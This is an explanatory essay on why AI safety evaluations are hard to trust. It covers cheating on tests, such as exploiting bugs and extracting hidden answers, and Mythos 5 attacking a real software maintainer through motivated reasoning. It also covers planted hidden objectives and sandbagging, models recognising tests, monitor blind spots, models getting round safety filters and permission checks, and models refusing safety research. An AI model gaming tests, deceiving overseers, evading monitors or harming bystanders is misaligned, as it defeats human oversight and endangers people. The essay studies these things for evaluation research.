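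All five models cheated in some of their runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

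GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, so its rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

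AISI used another language model as a monitor to read each run, including the tested model's written reasoning, and mark any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheats that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, AISI describes the cheating rates as lower bounds.

That is a sensible way to check a monitor, but the reference is still human judgement. Testing the monitor on cheats that people noticed can't show how often it misses the kind that people don't notice. The lower bound also assumes that few false alarms remain, since they would inflate the rates. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing any estimate of a model's abilities, and they believe that no undetected cheating has affected the results. They qualify this with "to the best of our knowledge", because an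 undetected cheat would look like an honest success.

AISI also asked the models about what they had done. Testers check a model's answer against the record of its actions. Asking is most useful when there is no good record, but then nobody can check the answer. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may have been genuine misunderstandings. If so, a sincere model could still give the wrong answer because it and the tester disagree about the rules.

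The remaining substitute is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. A monitor can compare this reasoning with the action that follows, and might catch a model planning to break a rule. But according to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. At other times, a model considered whether a step would be cheating, then took it anyway. Such incriminating reasoning is useful to a monitor, but its absence is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

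### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators treat cheating can determine what a test measures. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It usually uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

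METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

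The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Each treatment has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out meant METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, barely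 constrains the estimate.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was overt and that OpenAI's own monitoring had caught and reported similar behaviour inside the company. It says it might worry more if a future model showed much less cheating, because the model might have learned to avoid detection, whereas a factory inspector can take a low count of missing springs as good news.

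### Replaying the attack

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's attempt in July to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. During the attack, the model repeatedly described the project's maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know how much this belief, if it was one, explained the attack.

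When the record of a long task gets too long, an agent writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. Each model they tested continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet.

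This is close to a metamorphic test, because we can expect a well-behaved model to attack less often after learning that its target is a real bystander, even if we don't know the correct answer to every question about the maintainer. Mythos 5 did not attack less often, and with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers came close to testing whether Mythos 5 was ignoring the summary when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications. Attacks fell from 25 out of 25 to 3 out of 25, so the model could read the summary and usually obeyed the order in it, even though the facts behind that order had made no difference on their own. Even 3 attacks are alarming after an explicit prohibition, though developers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

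The researchers also stopped at the same point to question the models. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. Its answers kept improving with more clarifications, but its behaviour stayed the same. Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause real harm. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked.

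The size of this gap depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If a tester had asked only one of these questions, their view of the other three models would have depended on which one they asked.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often very poor. The researchers collected 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In the most common, Mythos 5 took the presence of a file called CLAUDE.md as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Plenty of human programmers have this file, which they use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 also argued that a well-designed exercise must have a solution, so the person it had decided to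 attack must be part of it. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was fake.

All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. In runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they don't know the details of the training.

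Reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor that relies on it. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because the model's mistaken reasoning made them look harmless. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports, however, that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the July attack immediately.

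To see whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI also wrote 100 new hacking scenarios and tested eight models on them. Each scenario named a permitted target and started after several failed attempts to solve the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
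|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

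A check that recorded only attacks would give Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, the two zeros at the bottom, the same perfect score. Yet GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical difficulties, such as trouble setting up an account, so it might well attack in a scenario where these were easier to overcome. This reading relies on the chain of thought, which is imperfect evidence, and the researchers describe their classification of reasons as only indicative.

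The outsiders in these simulations were fictional, unlike those in July. GPT-6 Astra noted in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. AISI had left the model out of its main analysis of the July replays for the same reason.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's investigation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company restarted the July run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This result is not directly comparable with AISI's 25 out of 25, because AISI restarted the model when it was just about to submit the code. XenoSpectrum's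 account suggests that the starting point matters, since recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but an attack almost never stopped once it had begun.

In both investigations, Mythos 5 did worst of the models compared and newer ones did much better. Anthropic thinks improved training may be part of the reason, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test.

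### Asking is a different test

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is an example of a problem psychologists have long worked on. If a questionnaire is meant to measure how outgoing people are, those who score high should also be more outgoing at parties and at work. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many popular safety tests do not measure how safe an AI agent is. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right. In one, the model is a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Almost any current model can pick the right answer. People read the total score as a measure of how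 safe or trustworthy the model is.

This reading depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers carry over to an agent built by adding software that gives the model tools, memory and a stream of information. The second is that good behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on agents because they think people have neglected the first assumption.

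Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files and that it could make a copy, then asks whether it would. An agent working at the company would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to work out from these that it was about to be replaced. Nobody would tell it that it could copy itself or ask whether it would. It would act in many small steps, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. A model that gives the right answer to the questionnaire might not recognise the situation as an agent, or might process it quite differently.

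A questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report the prediction honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their arguments and evidence preliminary, and leave open whether a model's answers always differ from its actions. They also accept that questionnaires can measure other things, such as how well a model predicts people's moral judgements.

AISI's replays give them unusually direct support because the replayed models answered from the same detailed summary that they acted on. A critic therefore can't blame the gap between answers and actions on a thin description in the questionnaire. Most of the models consistently said that attacking would harm a real person, whether they went on to attack often or never, so their answers hardly varied and couldn't help a tester tell the dangerous models from the safe ones. The replays covered only one kind of task,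 so they don't show that questionnaires fail everywhere. A bad answer may still be informative, since a model that recommends poisoning the child needs attention whatever it would do with tools.

### Planting a flaw to find

Researchers can, however, make their own reference. In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. The first team knows the right answer, so it can score the second team's methods.

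Software testers have done something similar since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in a program to measure how well testers find them. Suppose testers find 8 of 10 planted bugs and 20 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have also found about 80% of the natural bugs, so the program started with about 25 and about 5 remain. If the planted bugs are easier to find, the estimate of remaining bugs is too low.

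In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game of this kind. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a grader that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers made up a set of errors in such graders, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They trained a model on invented documents describing these errors, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the grader. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

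Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using the model's internals (the numerical activity inside it), its training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and it failed. Four teams and one model are too few to measure how reliably such audits work, but the exercise showed that auditors can find a hidden aim without knowing in advance what to look for.

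The training data also contained unusually good clues to the flaw, in documents describing the errors that the model exploited. A team that found these documents had most of what it needed to identify the flaw. When a model picks up a bad aim by accident, its developer is unlikely to find an explanation of it in the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a larger benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained the models to deny the behaviour when asked. An AI agent plays the auditor, so researchers can repeat the game many times with different tools. Some tools that looked good when tested separately did not help the agent find more of the planted behaviours. The most useful tools had other models write many varied prompts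 for the suspect model, and they helped more than tools for reading its internals.

Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Models that learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour itself, and extra training against confessing made the flaw even harder to find. An auditor's score therefore partly reflects the planting method. Because two artificial methods of producing the same flaw gave different detection rates, there is little reason to expect either rate to hold for a flaw that arose by accident.

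Auditing games can also show that auditors are less capable than they think. In late 2025, AISI published one that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The auditing team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. This kind of failure is fairly strong evidence against a method, because one that misses a flaw planted in a handful of models is unlikely to be dependable on a model that nobody has tampered with.

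Success in these games is harder to carry over. Some planted flaws, such as flattery, can show up in a short conversation if the auditor picks the right topic. Mythos 5's attack came after a long series of failed attempts at a difficult task, and a few simple questions about the maintainer would often have got reassuring answers. Researchers could make the games more realistic by planting flaws that appear only under similar pressure. They could also use models with flaws that arose unintentionally in training and were later diagnosed, such as the models Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. Even then, the collection would contain only flaws that somebody had already found.

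## Models that recognise a test

A bolt is the same size on an inspector's gauge as it is in the engine, but a language model can recognise a test from the material it is given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of the developer's test results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one new model, describes a simulated task in which Mythos 5 found a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. A machine was about to dispense it and no pharmacist was on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be, and concluded that it should raise the alarm but leave the prescription alone.

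The test measured what Mythos 5 does when it thinks it is being tested. It might well do the same in a real pharmacy, but a hospital would want to know whether it does.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A model may notice that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. It can do so without mentioning the test or acting on what it has noticed. It may also behave differently because it has noticed. If it behaves well in the test to serve a hidden aim, while being disposed to behave otherwise in use, this is strategic passing. These three claims need different evidence, though people often conflate them.

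Whether a model notices a test is the easiest thing to establish. Researchers can check whether it can tell records of tests from records of real use, or they can look for a difference in its internals between the two.

To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to keep the task the same and vary only whether the model takes it for a test. Comparing test results with real use doesn't show this, because the tasks differ too. A model may also answer a multiple-choice question differently from the same question in a chat simply because it learned different habits for the two formats. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines these format effects separately from test detection and from changes in safety behaviour. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of the three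 the benchmark measured.

Strategic passing is much harder to establish. The model would have to behave better when it suspects a test than when it doesn't, and the difference would have to serve the same end across situations. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it expects no consequences in a simulation. Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated may have had this effect in July, although Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the belief itself came from motivated reasoning.

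### Asking models to spot the test

The most direct way to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested is to ask it. Li and colleagues collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, ranging from short chats to long coding sessions, and showed them to 12 models. They followed each record with a question, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark or from ordinary use. For each model, they used a fifth of the records to choose the questions that worked best, up to five from a pool of 20.

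The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores depend on seemingly minor choices, such as which model wrote the replies in the real records. In one experiment, all the judges found coding sessions by Claude models more lifelike than sessions by GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the writing model explained about 11% of the variation in ratings and could change which models scored highest. The choice of questions also affects the scores. A set selected for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between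 the best and worst models.

Whether a model classes an exchange as a test also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 looked at two benchmarks built from realistic work. It almost never answered that the aim was to measure a model when asked about the motive behind the request, but it usually answered that the exchange was a test when asked where it came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a practical task.

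Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not check. The question might also suggest to the model that it is being tested. AUROC partly corrects for that, since raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change their order.

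*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of clue that a model is being tested. The format may be unnatural, as in a multiple-choice question. The model may recognise a well-known benchmark from its training data. Or the context may suggest that someone is testing a particular ability. As the title indicates, larger models rely more on context. This makes tests harder to disguise, because testers can fairly easily rewrite a multiple-choice question as a casual message but have more trouble hiding that a scenario exists to tempt the model into doing something.

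### Counting suspicions in words

Researchers can also search a model's answers and chain of thought for remarks about being in a test. Li and colleagues trace the first such report to Claude 3 Opus in 2024, whose output during a task included a remark that someone might have planted an odd sentence as a joke or to see if it was paying attention. A year later, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to tests in up to a third of its runs in one set of alignment tests.

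The problem became serious for Anthropic in autumn 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested in 20% of cases early in training and in 80% later. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released in October. Anthropic had used three families of extreme scenarios to see whether earlier models would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Like Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 often remarked that these were tests. Anthropic chose not to report the full results, saying it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

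This decision was sensible, because a low rate of blackmail would have looked like good news even if the model had only recognised a famous test. But the decision also left outsiders without a measurement of how the model would behave when it had an opportunity to blackmail someone.

Recent figures for how often models recognise a test vary widely. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, and called this a substantial increase. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says only that the rate was in line with earlier models. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length.

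These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because testers use different scenarios and count different things, such as single replies or whole investigations. An extreme scenario raises suspicion in almost any model. The drop from 80% for Sonnet 4.5 to 6% for Sonnet 5 therefore isn't evidence that the newer model is less aware of being tested.

The rate at which models say they suspect a test is also a lower bound on how often they suspect one. According to Li and colleagues, models that answer without a chain of thought mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

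### Reading the internals

To check whether a model suspects a test without saying so in its output, researchers examine its internal activations. They record activations for pairs of prompts that differ in one idea, such as an AI being tested and an AI having an ordinary conversation, and subtract one set from the other to get a direction. A tool called a probe then measures how far the model's activations in a new session lie along that direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model.

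Anthropic also uses a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. To build it, Anthropic trains one model to write a short description of a piece of activity and another to rebuild the activity from that description. Good descriptions make the activity easier to rebuild, but some descriptions include things that aren't in the activity, so Anthropic doesn't treat them as a reliable record of the model's thoughts.

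For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic applied this tool to its automated audits, in which another model plays the user and the surrounding computer system. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 sessions of real coding work at the company, the same signs appeared in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. The tasks may explain part of this gap, since the audits included many more alarming situations than ordinary coding does.

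In one audit, a user on an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its reasoning cited the danger of nuclear proliferation, but the descriptions of its internals referred to a safety evaluation. This is fairly good evidence that the model noticed the test. It doesn't show that noticing contributed to the refusal, since the model should refuse to buy uranium whether or not it suspects a test.

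Two months later, Anthropic compared three measures on Mythos 5: probes, descriptions, and the model's own estimate, given after each session, of how likely it was that the session had been a test. All three distinguished audits from real sessions. They were also higher for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, which suggests that they measure something real. But they agreed only weakly about individual sessions. Anthropic thinks there may be several kinds of awareness, or that the measures may be noisy or flawed. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has a ground truth for what a model suspects.

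Scenarios built from real coding sessions raised the least suspicion on all three measures. Probe readings for these were about the same as for real work, but the other two measures were still clearly higher. The results for Sonnet 5 were less consistent. Anthropic found that probes could not distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves, but the follow-up question could. The follow-up question failed for invented scenarios in a real coding environment. A developer who used only one of these measures could have concluded that the problem was solved for one type of scenario, when the other measure would have shown that it was not.

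### Weakening the signal

A better way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to weaken the internal signal of that recognition and leave the scenario unchanged. Researchers do this by subtracting a small amount of a probe's direction from the model's activations as it runs. If the model then behaves worse, recognising the test may have been improving its behaviour.

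Anthropic tried this on Mythos 5 with 200 audit scenarios, chosen to include many in which models tend to voice suspicion. It weakened three signals, one at a time. Since any interference with a model's internals might disturb its behaviour, Anthropic also weakened five directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. The table summarises the results.

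| Signal weakened | Spoken suspicion | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Clear fall | Clear rise |
| Having one's output monitored | No significant change | Some rise |
| Being in a test rather than a conversation | No more change than with the controls | No more change than with the controls |
| Five unrelated contrasts (controls) | No consistent change | Changes as large as in the first row, or smaller |

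Anthropic describes the rises in misbehaviour as modest. The largest were in accepting claims of permission that the model could not verify and in bypassing a required human approval. The model also cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it and deceived people slightly more often. It still rarely sought power or tried to preserve itself, and its help with weapons of mass destruction stayed near zero.

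An earlier experiment on a preliminary version of Mythos Preview gave a clearer result. Anthropic weakened three similar signals ten times as strongly, and each time the model voiced fewer suspicions and misbehaved moderately more. It still behaved better than unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Deception scores rose a little, but no session scored above 4 out of 10.

It is hard to know what these experiments changed. In the Mythos 5 experiment, some contrasts unrelated to testing raised misbehaviour about as much as the most effective test-related signal, so part of the rise may come from disturbing the model in any way. Tests and conversations may also differ in friendliness. Outside researchers found that changing the test-related signal may make a model more conversational, and Anthropic saw the same in some of its own experiments.

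Another possibility is that the model uses some of the same internal activity to suspect a test and to doubt a stranger's claim to have permission. Weakening that activity would then make the model more gullible, and it would misbehave more even if suspecting a test had never made it behave better. The misbehaviours that increased fit this explanation quite well.

The experiments could also understate the effect of awareness, because the researchers weakened a few signals only slightly and the model may have recognised tests in other ways. On balance, there is some evidence that awareness improves behaviour in tests, but little evidence that it hides an aim of the model's own. If it hid such an aim, weakening the awareness would probably bring out more power-seeking or self-preservation, but the model mostly became more compliant.

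### Sabotage tests that models could recognise

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) shows how a model's awareness of being tested complicates a good result. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The company asked them to help change or monitor a model's behaviour, for example to make it less inclined to preserve itself. Sometimes the model to be changed was the assistant itself. In every scenario, the assistant had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose.

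A grader model flagged a small number of runs as sabotage. AISI staff read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms, usually because the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

AISI measured how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read its full reasoning, so this result isn't reassuring.

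AISI then asked the models to tell its tests from real coding sessions by its own staff. To find out whether they recognised the simulated environment or the task, it first gave them the staff's ordinary tasks in the simulated environment. The best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and most scored below 50%. But the models separated the sabotage scenarios from real sessions with high accuracy, often citing the high stakes. This suggests that they recognised the kind of scenario used in tests rather than the simulated environment.

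The absence of sabotage is therefore expected from well-behaved models, but also from models that would sabotage research only when confident they wouldn't be caught. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results initial evidence, which seems right. A model that sabotaged research carelessly would probably have been caught, so the results make careless sabotage less likely.

Two anecdotes suggest, though only weakly, that the tests did capture something about behaviour in use. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research they objected to. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests in AISI's work, one of them for help formatting the text of the study's own scenarios. The preview refused one of the two as well.

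OpenAI has a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. One of its tests gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read together with the findings on awareness. The 0% result may still reflect real improvement, since noticing a test doesn't reliably make Astra behave well, as its attacks in AISI's October scenarios showed.

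### When awareness does no harm

Many researchers think, with good reason, that a model's awareness of being tested is often harmless. A person taking a driving test knows that an examiner is watching, but still has to be able to park. Similarly, a model that solves a hard programming problem has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the benchmark. And if a model refuses to build a weapon for reasons that would apply anywhere, noticing the test doesn't change its decision.

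Anthropic remains fairly confident that it can find major alignment problems in Mythos 5. Its earlier models have behaved in deployment much as tests predicted, and weakening the internal signals of test recognition changed behaviour only modestly. Some of the dangers it worries about most, such as a model tampering with its successor's training, would arise inside Anthropic, where the company can base realistic tests on its many real sessions.

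It also argues, more speculatively, that some scenarios are so strange that a model would suspect a test even if they really happened. Suspicion during the test would then not be a flaw, because the model would be just as suspicious of the real event. AISI makes a similar point about tasks that look suspicious wherever they occur.

This is plausible but only partly comforting. If a model treats a real emergency as a test, it may also treat the people in it as imaginary. In September, Anthropic added a check for models that take dangerous actions after deciding that their surroundings aren't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did this much less than Mythos 5. When the company examined the internals of an early version of Mythos 5.1, one pattern it found was the model knowingly failing a refusal test while treating the environment as fake. That model looked worse because it recognised the test, so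 a developer who assumed that recognising a test always makes a model look better would misread the result.

In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents are a reason for caution about the argument from past experience, because the tests run before Mythos 5's release had not led people to expect what it did in July.

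### Volkswagen's two modes

Engineers have already had to inspect products that behaved differently when tested. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. Regulators ran this test in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's driven wheels on rollers. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the test, the car kept its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, within the legal limit. On the road, it switched to another mode and emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

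The people who exposed the cheat found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean on the road and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University who had developed portable instruments for measuring emissions after an earlier scandal. In that case, seven makers of lorry engines settled with the US government in 1998 over software that let emissions rise during motorway driving.

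The engineers connected instruments to the exhaust pipes of three cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the test in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

This gap did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. Many other diesel cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, partly because the official tests were gentle. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulators tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. They also ran a laboratory test that repeated one part of the official test over and over, and emissions rose as it went on. Volkswagen admitted cheating only in September 2015, after the regulators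 refused to approve its 2016 models.

The three claims needed very different evidence in this case. Driving the same car in the laboratory and on the road established that its behaviour changed. Security researchers later found the code that detected the test. Prosecutors used documents and testimony to establish what the people responsible intended, which the exhaust measurements could not have shown.

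Regulators then changed how they test. Within a week of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet, and it declined to describe the new tests. The European Union was already developing a road test with portable instruments, which became part of the approval of new car models in 2017 and applied to all new cars from 2019. Since 2020, national authorities in the EU have also had to check cars already in use, and the European Commission can run its own checks and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

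### Road tests for AI

A safety engineer could reasonably see a model that reacts to being tested as a familiar inspection problem, and recommend that AI developers check models without warning and while they are in use. Both kinds of check can be applied to AI, though they work differently there than in aviation or manufacturing.

An unannounced inspection works on people because it gives them no time to prepare. A model doesn't usually prepare between sessions, since it starts each one with the same weights. Whether the test was announced therefore matters much less than whether the session contains clues that it is a test, so the closest equivalent of a surprise inspection is a test that looks like ordinary work. Unlike road testers, AI developers can copy a real session and run a new model from any point in it, even thousands of times. Anthropic's audits based on real coding sessions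 do something like this.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed another version that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. But the earlier replies still come from an older model and may read differently. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine of the last messages, and which model wrote the original replies still explained about 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked. They recommend using real conversations by models from the same family where possible.

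Monitoring a model at work is the equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road, and the developer doesn't have to make anything look real. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model got round safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic found no open malice or long-running deception. These results are better evidence about ordinary work at Anthropic than any staged scenario could provide.

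Road tests had two advantages that AI monitoring often lacks. First, an instrument in the boot measures nitrogen oxides, and the law sets a limit to compare the result with, whereas a monitor for an AI model has to judge whether an action was acceptable. Second, the Volkswagens polluted on almost every drive, so a few weeks of testing with three cars were enough to reveal a large problem. A model may behave well in millions of routine sessions and badly only in some rare situation.

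Waiting for that situation to arise in use could be dangerous. Volkswagen's excess emissions did serious harm, but the harm built up over years of driving, so even late action by regulators could limit it. An AI agent with access to a power grid or a weapons laboratory could do irreversible damage in one session. Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can do and watching it closely, but a model may be able to recognise those conditions too.

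Checks on models in real use are therefore most informative about work that models already do often, such as programming. For unfamiliar and dangerous work, developers still depend on staged tests. Anthropic says it has no reliable source of real sessions with stakes as high as those in its most extreme audits. Without such sessions, it can't tell whether a model that suspects a test in one of these audits would be just as suspicious in the real situation.

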